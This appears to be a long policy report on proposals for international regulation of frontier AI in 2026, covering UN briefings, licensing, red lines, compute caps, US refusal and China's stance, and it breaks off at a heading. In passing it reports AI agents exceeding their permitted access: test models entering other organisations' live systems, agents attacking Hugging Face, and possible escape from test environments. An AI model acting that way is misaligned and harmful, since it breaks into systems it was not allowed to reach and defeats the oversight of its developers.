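AFP described international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream", which is fair if it means rules that would soon bind the United States and China. A statement of principles is easier, because the General Assembly can adopt one by majority. Guterres will not be in office to help get one adopted, because his term ends in December. Member states had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke.

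### What the briefers asked of the Security Council

Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Delangue gave the UN Security Council four overlapping lists of requests on 23 September. Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thought every country could support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

A ban on that use would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits almost every state from developing such weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 orders states to keep them away from non-state groups. A ban would matter more if it also covered what a model can do. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, described the request as an agreement on "not letting AI build biological weapons", which suggests that developers would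 have a duty to ensure their models do not help. Such a duty is harder to define, since the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine. Heron's developer would have to change little, because leading companies already train their models to refuse such requests. Developers of open-weight models would find it much harder to comply, since users can remove the refusals.

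Amodei made two broader requests, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do and verify one another's commitments. He also asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter to global security. Altman also asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting, as well as secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about emerging threats.

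Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident, which would determine most of what companies report. The July attack on Hugging Face would count under any sensible definition, but other cases are less clear. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models it was testing got into other organisations' live systems four times. A company could argue that an intrusion of this kind was only a near miss if it did no damage. If each company draws that line for itself, the number of reported incidents will mostly reflect how candid the companies are.

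Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was attacked in July, went furthest on disclosure by suggesting mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. The attack involved about 17,600 actions over five days, according to the company's timeline. Both defenders and attackers can learn far more from such a record than from a company's summary, so the traces would probably have to be shared through something like Altman's secure channels until the victims had repaired the flaws. Delangue argued for wider use of open-source AI, rather than holding models back, to keep control from concentrating in a few companies or countries.

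If governments wrote all of this into law, Heron's developer would have to run a standard set of tests before release. It would also have to report any escape from a test environment during the two months of internal use. The tests would cost little compared with training. Reporting an incident could be expensive, because it could lead to lawsuits and scare off customers, so governments would need to penalize companies that fail to report or protect those that do.

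Amodei and Altman were largely asking for rules that their own companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, could already meet. That should make outsiders a little wary, since such rules are a greater burden on competitors that do less testing. But a rule that only brought those competitors up to the leaders' standard would still be worth having.

### Singapore's framework convention

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The headline of Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, is firmer than his statement, since he asked states only to explore one. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework that week.

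A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols. States begin by agreeing on definitions and aims, setting up a conference of the parties that meets regularly and a secretariat to serve it, and usually promising to report on what they are doing at home. They negotiate a protocol once they can agree on more specific duties. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state that has joined the convention is not bound by a protocol until it ratifies that too.

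The UN climate convention of 1992, Garekar's example, worked this way. It committed its parties to the general aim of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for developed countries' emissions five years later. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol.

A government can join such a convention before it knows the detailed rules, and joining gives it a seat in the negotiations over them. A sceptical government can also join and then refuse every protocol. This looseness is probably the main attraction for frontier AI, which both superpowers might be willing to discuss but neither is ready to limit.

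The main difficulty is that AI changes faster than states can negotiate treaties. Amodei told the Security Council that four years earlier AI "could barely write a line of code" and that it now writes most of Anthropic's code. A protocol that took five years to negotiate would cover models that nobody uses any more. Drafters could avoid some of this delay by putting technical details, such as capability thresholds, in an annex that the parties can amend by vote. Each amendment would bind every party that did not object by a deadline. Several shipping treaties work this way, but governments accept the procedure more readily for lifeboat design than for limits on a highly valuable industry.

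Heron's developer would not have to do anything new when the convention took effect. The US government, if it had joined, would send the secretariat a report on its national policy. The company would face specific duties only after states had agreed on a protocol and the United States had ratified it and implemented it in American law. Until then, the company's only expense from the convention would probably be sending lobbyists to the conference.

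The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence, and gives each party considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies. A state could comply with it fully without testing Heron for loss of control.

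Balakrishnan argued against going further than his own idea. "It is too late to call for a halt," he said, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and said rules "do not stop us or slow us down".

This is hard to fault as a forecast of what Washington and Beijing would sign in 2026, but it is weaker as an argument about AI itself. Balakrishnan said the genie was out of the bottle, which is true of models that already exist, but a halt would apply to models that nobody has built yet. Bengio had told the Security Council three days earlier that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of choices, and that companies which say they would slow down if they could are able to. He is right about any one company, but a company that slows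 down alone cannot make its rivals follow. Safety rules, like brakes, do slow things down, and a rule that never delayed a model would do little for safety.

### An agency like the ITU or the IAEA

Balakrishnan said that AI might also need an international institution to set common technical standards. He gave two very different examples, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

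The ITU began in 1865 by connecting national telegraph networks. It now allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards, most of them voluntary. Manufacturers follow the standards because a phone that doesn't meet them may not connect to other people's networks. AI developers have no similar reason to follow safety standards, since Heron would run just as well if its developer ignored them. An AI agency on the ITU's model would therefore depend on others, such as insurers, large customers or governments, to enforce its standards, for example by making them a condition of sale. Heron's developer would be expected to send engineers to the agency's committees and test Heron to the published standard, but the agency could do nothing if the developer refused.

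The IAEA, founded in 1957, also publishes safety standards, which is the function Balakrishnan mentioned. Most people who want an IAEA for AI are thinking of its inspectors. States declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors visit to check that none has gone missing. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need a similar international authority to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. In 2026, Altman asked the Security Council for much less, namely common standards and incident reporting.

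Inspectors would make Heron more expensive. The company would declare its data centres and the planned training run to the US government, which would pass the declaration to the agency. Foreign inspectors would then check it, and the company would worry about how close they came to the model's parameters, which a thief could copy in hours. Whether inspectors could verify the declaration without access to the parameters is a difficult question.

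The IAEA is also an awkward model for political reasons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states open some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect Kenya and Finland thoroughly but let the United States and China decide what to show it. The IAEA also doesn't punish violations itself. Its board can report them to the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto the response.

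### Licences

Under all these designs, Heron would reach its customers unless somebody found a reason to stop it. With a licence, the company could not proceed until a regulator was satisfied. Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI as they do nuclear power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). In June, Amodei had proposed a halfway position, with mandatory third-party testing and a government power to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks (Miami Herald, *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*).

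A power to block requires the government to show that Heron is dangerous, while a licence requires the company to show that it is safe. If the evidence is too poor to show either, Heron goes on sale under a power to block but stays in the laboratory under a licence. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". If he is right, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application for the most capable models, and the licence would amount to a halt until the science improved.

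Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. A licensing authority would ask for roughly the same evidence, but Altman's version includes no such authority and could leave each company to judge its own evidence.

The timing of the application also matters a great deal. If the company needed a licence only before release, it could still use Heron internally for two months, during which an agent might escape or start improving its successor. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants licences both before development and before release. A regulator could then cover the internal period, but the model would not yet exist when the company first applied, so the regulator would have to judge it by the company's plans, its security and the behaviour of smaller models.

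National regulators would presumably issue the licences, as they do for nuclear reactors. Countries would agree to apply the same standard, so that a developer could not just move to a more lenient country. Aguirre addressed his demands to every country without waiting for a treaty. He also asked them to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, hold companies liable for the harm their systems cause, and hold executives criminally liable when that harm is serious.

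The fees would hardly matter to Heron's developer compared with the wait, during which it would pay for idle capacity and earn nothing from the new model. If rivals release better models every few months, a six-month review could take up most of the time in which Heron would sell well. A common standard would reduce this disadvantage by making rivals wait too, but only in countries that adopted it.

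### Red lines

A red line is a capability or use that states agree to prohibit outright. In September 2025, a year before the leaders' appeal, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris declaration, helped organise the call.

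The signatories asked for "robust enforcement mechanisms" but did not commit to one list of prohibitions. The campaign offered examples instead. Some concern what people do with AI: giving it authority over nuclear launches, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, using it for mass surveillance or social scoring, and passing an AI system off as a human being. Others would prohibit systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. States would also prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

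Red lines would burden the developer of an ordinary model less than licensing would, because anything they don't prohibit needs no approval. Heron, however, is close to several red lines. Its developer would have to show that it could shut Heron down at once and that Heron would not help with a biological weapon. The company could probably keep selling access through its own servers, where it can watch for attacks and cut off customers. If it published Heron's parameters, anyone could run the model as a hacking agent, and the release might well count as uncontrolled.

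The prohibition on self-improvement would restrict less than it seems to, because the company wants Heron to work on its successor and would readily authorise that in writing. If one manager's signature covered two months of automated research, the prohibition would stop only accidents. Negotiators could require approval for each step or give the decision to a regulator, but then they would be back to licensing.

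This illustrates a general weakness of red lines. Governments can easily agree on a short prohibition because each imagines a different boundary, and the hard bargaining starts when they have to write a test for whether it has been crossed. But a list of red lines would give them something definite to test for, which a framework of principles would not. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on a list, and too little of the year remains to negotiate one.

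### A halt

The most restrictive designs would stop AI development above some level, and the narrowest of these would end one kind of research. Aguirre wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. Under such a halt, Heron's developer could train and sell the model if it obtained its licences, but could not use it to build the next one. The developer would lose more than two months of research, because a company that expects AI to do a growing share of its development would have to rely on people again.

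Campaigners also want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The declaration does not specify who would decide that these conditions had been met. It also contains no test that Heron's developer could use to determine whether Heron is a step towards superintelligence or just a very good product.

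Draft treaties avoid that problem by limiting compute, which people can measure before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one in 2023 that would set a global cap on the compute used to develop a system. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Aaron Scher and colleagues envisage a coalition led by the United States and China.

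MIRI's draft would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal only if monitored. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

Heron needs 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. At an even pace, its 100-day training run would reach the limit in about two hours and 24 minutes. The limit would also have ruled out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which outside researchers estimate took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the chip rule, a group of chips small enough to escape registration is too slow to break the main limit in any useful time. Sixteen H100s working at a typical 40 per cent of their theoretical speed perform about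 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, they can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a ceiling that is safe today may not be in three years. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training. This may be the most intrusive part of the draft, because enforcing a research ban, unlike counting data centres, requires a government to monitor what scientists write, discuss and try out on small machines.

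Each government would enforce the rules at home, and a new international body would monitor compliance. The draft also lets parties act against any state trying to build superintelligence, even one that hasn't joined. They would normally try trade restrictions and other pressure first, but as a last resort they could sabotage the state's hardware or destroy it by military force. MIRI argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a state that hasn't joined cannot treat building it as a purely domestic matter.

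Heron's developer would have to cancel the model. It could continue to sell existing ones, since MIRI wants people to keep the AI applications they already use safely, and it would save the enormous cost of training new ones. But investors have paid for chips, power stations and laboratories expecting much more capable systems, and much of that investment would lose its value. Patients and scientists would lose whatever those systems might have discovered. MIRI considers these losses worth accepting to avoid human extinction, so the case for its treaty depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is and whether a halt would make it less likely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

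## Why the United States refuses international limits

Almost every design for binding rules on frontier AI needs American consent. President Trump refused it in his General Assembly speech of 22 September, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

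The United States has better reasons for refusing than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests. Most of them do not depend on AI being harmless, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still not want the UN to manage the danger. Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax", but he also told the Assembly that "we have to be careful". A week earlier he had acknowledged a need for some regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

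One argument in the speech does deny the danger. Trump said AI's critics were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 12-year figure seems to come from a misreading of a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. The report did not predict that everyone would die. Even a real failed forecast about the climate would be weak evidence about AI, and many of the people now warning about AI are the scientists and executives who build it.

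### Keeping the lead

"We're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else," Trump told the Assembly, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026). A few days earlier he had said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). On 29 September he said that the race would have no second place. Asked about cooperation with China, he replied, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

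This is an argument about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose the United States is a year ahead and both countries agree to stop at the same level of capability. American companies reach that level first and wait, and Chinese companies catch up a year later. Both countries may be safer, but the United States has given up a year's lead, while China has given up only the chance to overtake. If the lead matters for military strength, the leader loses more under a rule that treats both countries equally. Cheating would make this worse, and US officials doubt that Chinese companies face the same pressure from courts, journalists and whistleblowers as American companies do. Even Dario Amodei accepted much of this reasoning in his September essay, which limited any slowdown to the length of the American lead.

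But the best time for the United States to negotiate is while it is ahead. It can accept some delay if its lead will last, and it will get worse terms later if the lead is going to shrink. Refusing to discuss limits because of a lead makes sense mainly if the country expects to stay ahead, or if winning ends the contest for good. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" depends on winning being permanent, and Trump has not explained why it would be. A lead also doesn't protect Americans from accidents caused by their own companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents.

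How much a slowdown would help China depends on how quickly its developers could catch up. Trump's actions have been less absolute than his words. He agreed with Xi Jinping on a channel for AI incidents only days before asking why he would want to do anything.

### The cost to growth

Trump told the Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He had opened the speech with the economy, citing 80 stock market records in 12 months and $21 trillion in promised investment, according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. He also said his administration had worked to remove "every single unnecessary regulation". America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, similarly said that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage.

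There is a serious economic case against international limits. If a rule delays a model that would have helped find a new drug, some patients die who would have lived. Nobody can name those patients, and regulators have to answer for accidents but not for these deaths, so they tend to be too cautious. An international regulator might be worse, because most of the governments voting for caution would lose few jobs and little tax revenue from it, and because a bad treaty is harder to repeal than a bad law.

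The strength of the growth argument depends on the rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would add $100 billion a year to the economy. Delaying it a month for testing would cost about $8 billion. If a serious failure would do $1 trillion of damage, the delay is worth its cost as long as testing lowers the chance of that failure by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A halt would give up the $100 billion every year, so the growth argument is much stronger against a halt than against a month of testing. Trump's reply would have suited a proposal for a halt, but the September Call did not propose one.

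AI growth also needs public consent, and the administration knows this. Rugaber and colleagues describe bipartisan grassroots opposition to data centres. Trump predicted that the centres would become "very popular", but also suggested that continued opposition would force them overseas. People may be more willing to live beside a data centre if they think somebody competent is checking what runs in it.

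### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor who was Trump's AI adviser, answered Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. In posts quoted by Garekar, he said the essay smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

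Safety rules for frontier AI could favor large companies. Testing costs burden small developers most, and large companies can spare engineers to sit on standards committees, where their existing practices tend to become the standard. A global standard would give large companies this advantage in every market at once.

Sacks wanted the companies to act alone. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability.

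Events since then have partly supported him. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns on 28 September, without waiting for a treaty, and Sam Altman had told the Security Council that his company had "unilaterally slowed down in the past". ABC News also pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models soon after their leaders called for pacing. That looks hypocritical, or at least as if the companies want credit for restraint before they have exercised much of it.

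Sacks is right that a company does not need permission to slow down, but he offers no assurance that its rivals will slow down too. Amodei told the Council that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company".

Legislators can reduce the danger of regulatory capture by exempting small companies. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Such exemptions do not stop large companies from influencing the content of the tests, so this part of Sacks's charge still holds.

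Trump's own suspicion of AI executives is hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation would entrench the leading companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might bankrupt the leading companies and mild ones might entrench them, but the same rules could hardly do both, so the administration would need to say which kind it is rejecting.

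### Sovereignty and centralised control

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the plainest official statement of the sovereignty argument at the Security Council in September 2025. He said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he preferred voluntary cooperation between independent nations. A year later he made the same point more mildly, warning the Council against letting dialogue drift towards global governance.

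The administration's objections are more specific in the AI Action Plan, which says that too many efforts at the UN, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and similar bodies have produced burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct. It also objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan still says that the United States supports like-minded countries working together.

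This argument has force even for people who do not share Trump's view of the UN. An institution that decided who could train which model would have great power over the world's economies and armies, and American voters could not remove its officials. If it gave each state one vote, governments with no AI industry could restrict the few that have one. Some of those governments censor their own citizens and might classify models that criticise them as unsafe. People who fear that AI will concentrate power have good reason to ask who would control such an institution.

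This objection applies mainly to an international body that would take decisions away from national governments, which the September Call did not propose. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions and decline to ratify treaties, so no UN body could impose limits on it without its agreement. International bodies can also set standards while leaving decisions to governments. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards for aircraft, and a government that does not follow one must notify the organization of the difference. American officials still certify American aircraft. A similar AI institution would let American officials decide on each model, but they would have to tell other governments where American rules fell short of the international standards.

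The United States has opposed much weaker bodies than that. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the Scientific Panel, 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

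The panel has no power to dictate anything. A better defence of the American vote is that such panels can lead to international agreements. The UN's climate panel began work in 1988, governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. Trump has withdrawn the United States from that agreement twice. An administration that regrets that outcome could reasonably object at the first step, but it then has to oppose gathering evidence because of what other countries might ask for after reading it. The vote did not stop the panel, which published its first findings five months later.

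### The powers Washington already has

Trump told the Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later he added the FBI and the CIA. He said he believed people would use frontier models for good, and "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

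Unlike the UN, a national government has police, courts, spies and engineers with security clearances, and the AI companies are on its territory. The Action Plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. An international agency would need years to build similar expertise, and would then need the US government's permission to send in its staff.

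But the agencies Trump named are poorly suited to the problem. The FBI can arrest someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network. It has much weaker grounds to act when a model breaks in on its own during a test, because criminal law usually requires a person who intended the crime. The CIA has no police powers, and none of the three agencies is responsible for testing models before release. The Justice Department is supposed to watch AI, but in December 2025 Trump also ordered it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

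Civil courts may fill part of the gap. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If they win, other developers will have a strong financial reason to be careful. But Anthropic, in its share prospectus, calls possible claims over its chatbots "significant and unpredictable" and says it is unclear which laws apply. Until courts define developers' legal duties, companies cannot plan their precautions around them.

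The strongest evidence that the US government can restrain AI developers on its own comes from June 2026. The White House blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and both models stayed off the market for twenty days. No international body could have acted so fast. The administration used its power to stop a dangerous model even though it tells other countries that nobody needs such a power.

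According to Garekar, the White House used export control law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. Congress wrote the export laws mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. These laws let officials require a licence before a technology goes abroad, and sometimes before a company shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. They contain no test of whether a model is safe, so Anthropic could not learn from them what it had to prove in order to sell its models again. They are also poorly suited to supervising a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

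In the same month, Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. The two measures work poorly together, because a company may decline a review and officials who have published no standard can then block its product at their discretion. Developers might reasonably prefer a law. The arrangement also depends heavily on who is president, and voters will elect a new one in 2028. Trump seems to regard this dependence as an advantage. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

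### The accord of 29 September

A week after his speech at the UN, Trump invited AI executives to the White House and signed a two-page agreement with six of them: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not for AI that far surpasses people.

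Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is "robust internal controls" on what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that the company acts.

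*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories add that it could eventually be sensible to write these measures into law.

The accord is surprisingly close in substance to the September Call. Both propose independent evaluation, and both respond to models that gained unauthorized access to systems. The accord goes further in one respect: its controls apply during training, while the Call demands testing only before deployment. The president calls the fear of AI a hoax, but he has signed a document about stopping models from hacking. He still differs from the 20 leaders mostly on whether anyone may compel a company to take these steps.

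Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to consult the industry and then name someone to oversee it. Each company picks its own auditor, and the passages made public set no penalty for ignoring the auditor and no capability threshold at which a company must stop. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what is in the accord.

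Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favorably. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, he calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt quickly, and the people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that made it. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

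Trust became harder the same day, when The New York Times reported, in Duball's summary, that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If so, people at the company saw the problem but lacked the power to make anyone listen. The accord's board committee might have helped if its members had been willing to delay a product, but an outside regulator would not have had to choose between safety and the company's revenue.

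Sacks's charge of regulatory capture also applies here. Six of the industry's most powerful companies will meet to write standards that the government may later turn into law, and no start-up, university or consumer group signed with them. The risk of capture is at least as great in this process as in a UN agency on which those companies have no seat.

### Dissent in Congress

Only Congress could turn the accord into law, and its leaders say something should be done but don't agree on what. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force report on AI and that consensus was elusive. According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation.

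Some of the dissenters belong to Trump's own party. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. Two months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, which suggests that senators favour deregulation less than the White House does. Neither the bill nor the vote produced a federal safety law.

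Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover existing systems. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The bill has not become law, and nothing suggests that two-thirds of the Senate would approve a similar treaty. Refusing limits at the UN is Trump's policy, but a president who wanted to reverse it would still need those votes.

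### Technology for allies

The administration also tells other countries that they have more to gain from American technology than from common rules. The Action Plan proposes to export the whole American "technology stack", from chips to models, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that those countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States does not meet their demand. Kratsios made this case at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that real sovereignty in AI meant owning and using the best technology.

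This offer is attractive to a health ministry with no chips and few engineers. American companies can supply a working model this year, while a UN framework might not arrive until next year and a protocol would take longer. Washington also gains influence, because a country that builds its public services on American systems will probably adopt American technical standards too.

Countries that want American AI technology can also want it checked for safety, however. The United Arab Emirates has staked much of its economic future on American chips, yet it signed the September Call. Close American allies such as Canada, Australia and Germany also signed, as did the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that advanced chip factories depend on.

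The block in June gave these governments another reason to want common rules. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models because of a decision their governments had no say in, under a law that treats foreigners as the risk. Washington may have been right about the safeguards, but countries that rely on American AI now know that a president can withdraw it without notice. With shared standards, they would at least know when to expect that.

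## Why China and Russia support UN talks but not a slowdown

China voted for the Scientific Panel that the United States opposed, and its diplomats praise the UN at almost every meeting on AI. Yet when American executives asked for slower development in September, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because nothing the UN has set up so far requires a Chinese company to hold back a model. Russia also supports UN talks, but its conditions would make it very hard for the talks to produce limits.

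### The UN as the main channel

Xi Jinping set out China's basic position in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 his government followed it with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, backing the UN's work on AI and calling for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. On safety, the government asked states to assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats, all of which a government could do without slowing any developer down.

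At a UN meeting in Xi'an in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, called for universally accepted international rules and for "equal participation, equal decision-making, and equal benefits for all countries" (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*). He warned against a return to the law of the jungle, in which a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources. He also quoted Xi's demand in July that the world avoid "new historical injustices" in AI.

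Equal decision-making suits China in the General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes and many share its complaints about access to technology. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. But China has not offered to give up its veto in the Security Council, a power most states lack.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, has objected for years to rules written by a few states. In December 2024 he told the Council that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). At the Council meeting of 23 September 2026, he said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology and suppliers. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he argued that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick sides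 would split technical standards and keep systems from working together, which he called a serious hidden danger to global security. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

On 24 November he asked the Council to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The remark was fairly obviously aimed at the United States, which cites national security to justify its restrictions on chip sales to China.

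Chinese officials also say they give equal weight to development and security, which Sun compared to the wings of a bird. Officials can use this principle to support almost any policy, since it doesn't establish which takes priority when a safety test would delay a product. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, repeats the principle but, in the same sentence, calls the promotion of AI innovation "the first task".

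### The organisation in Shanghai

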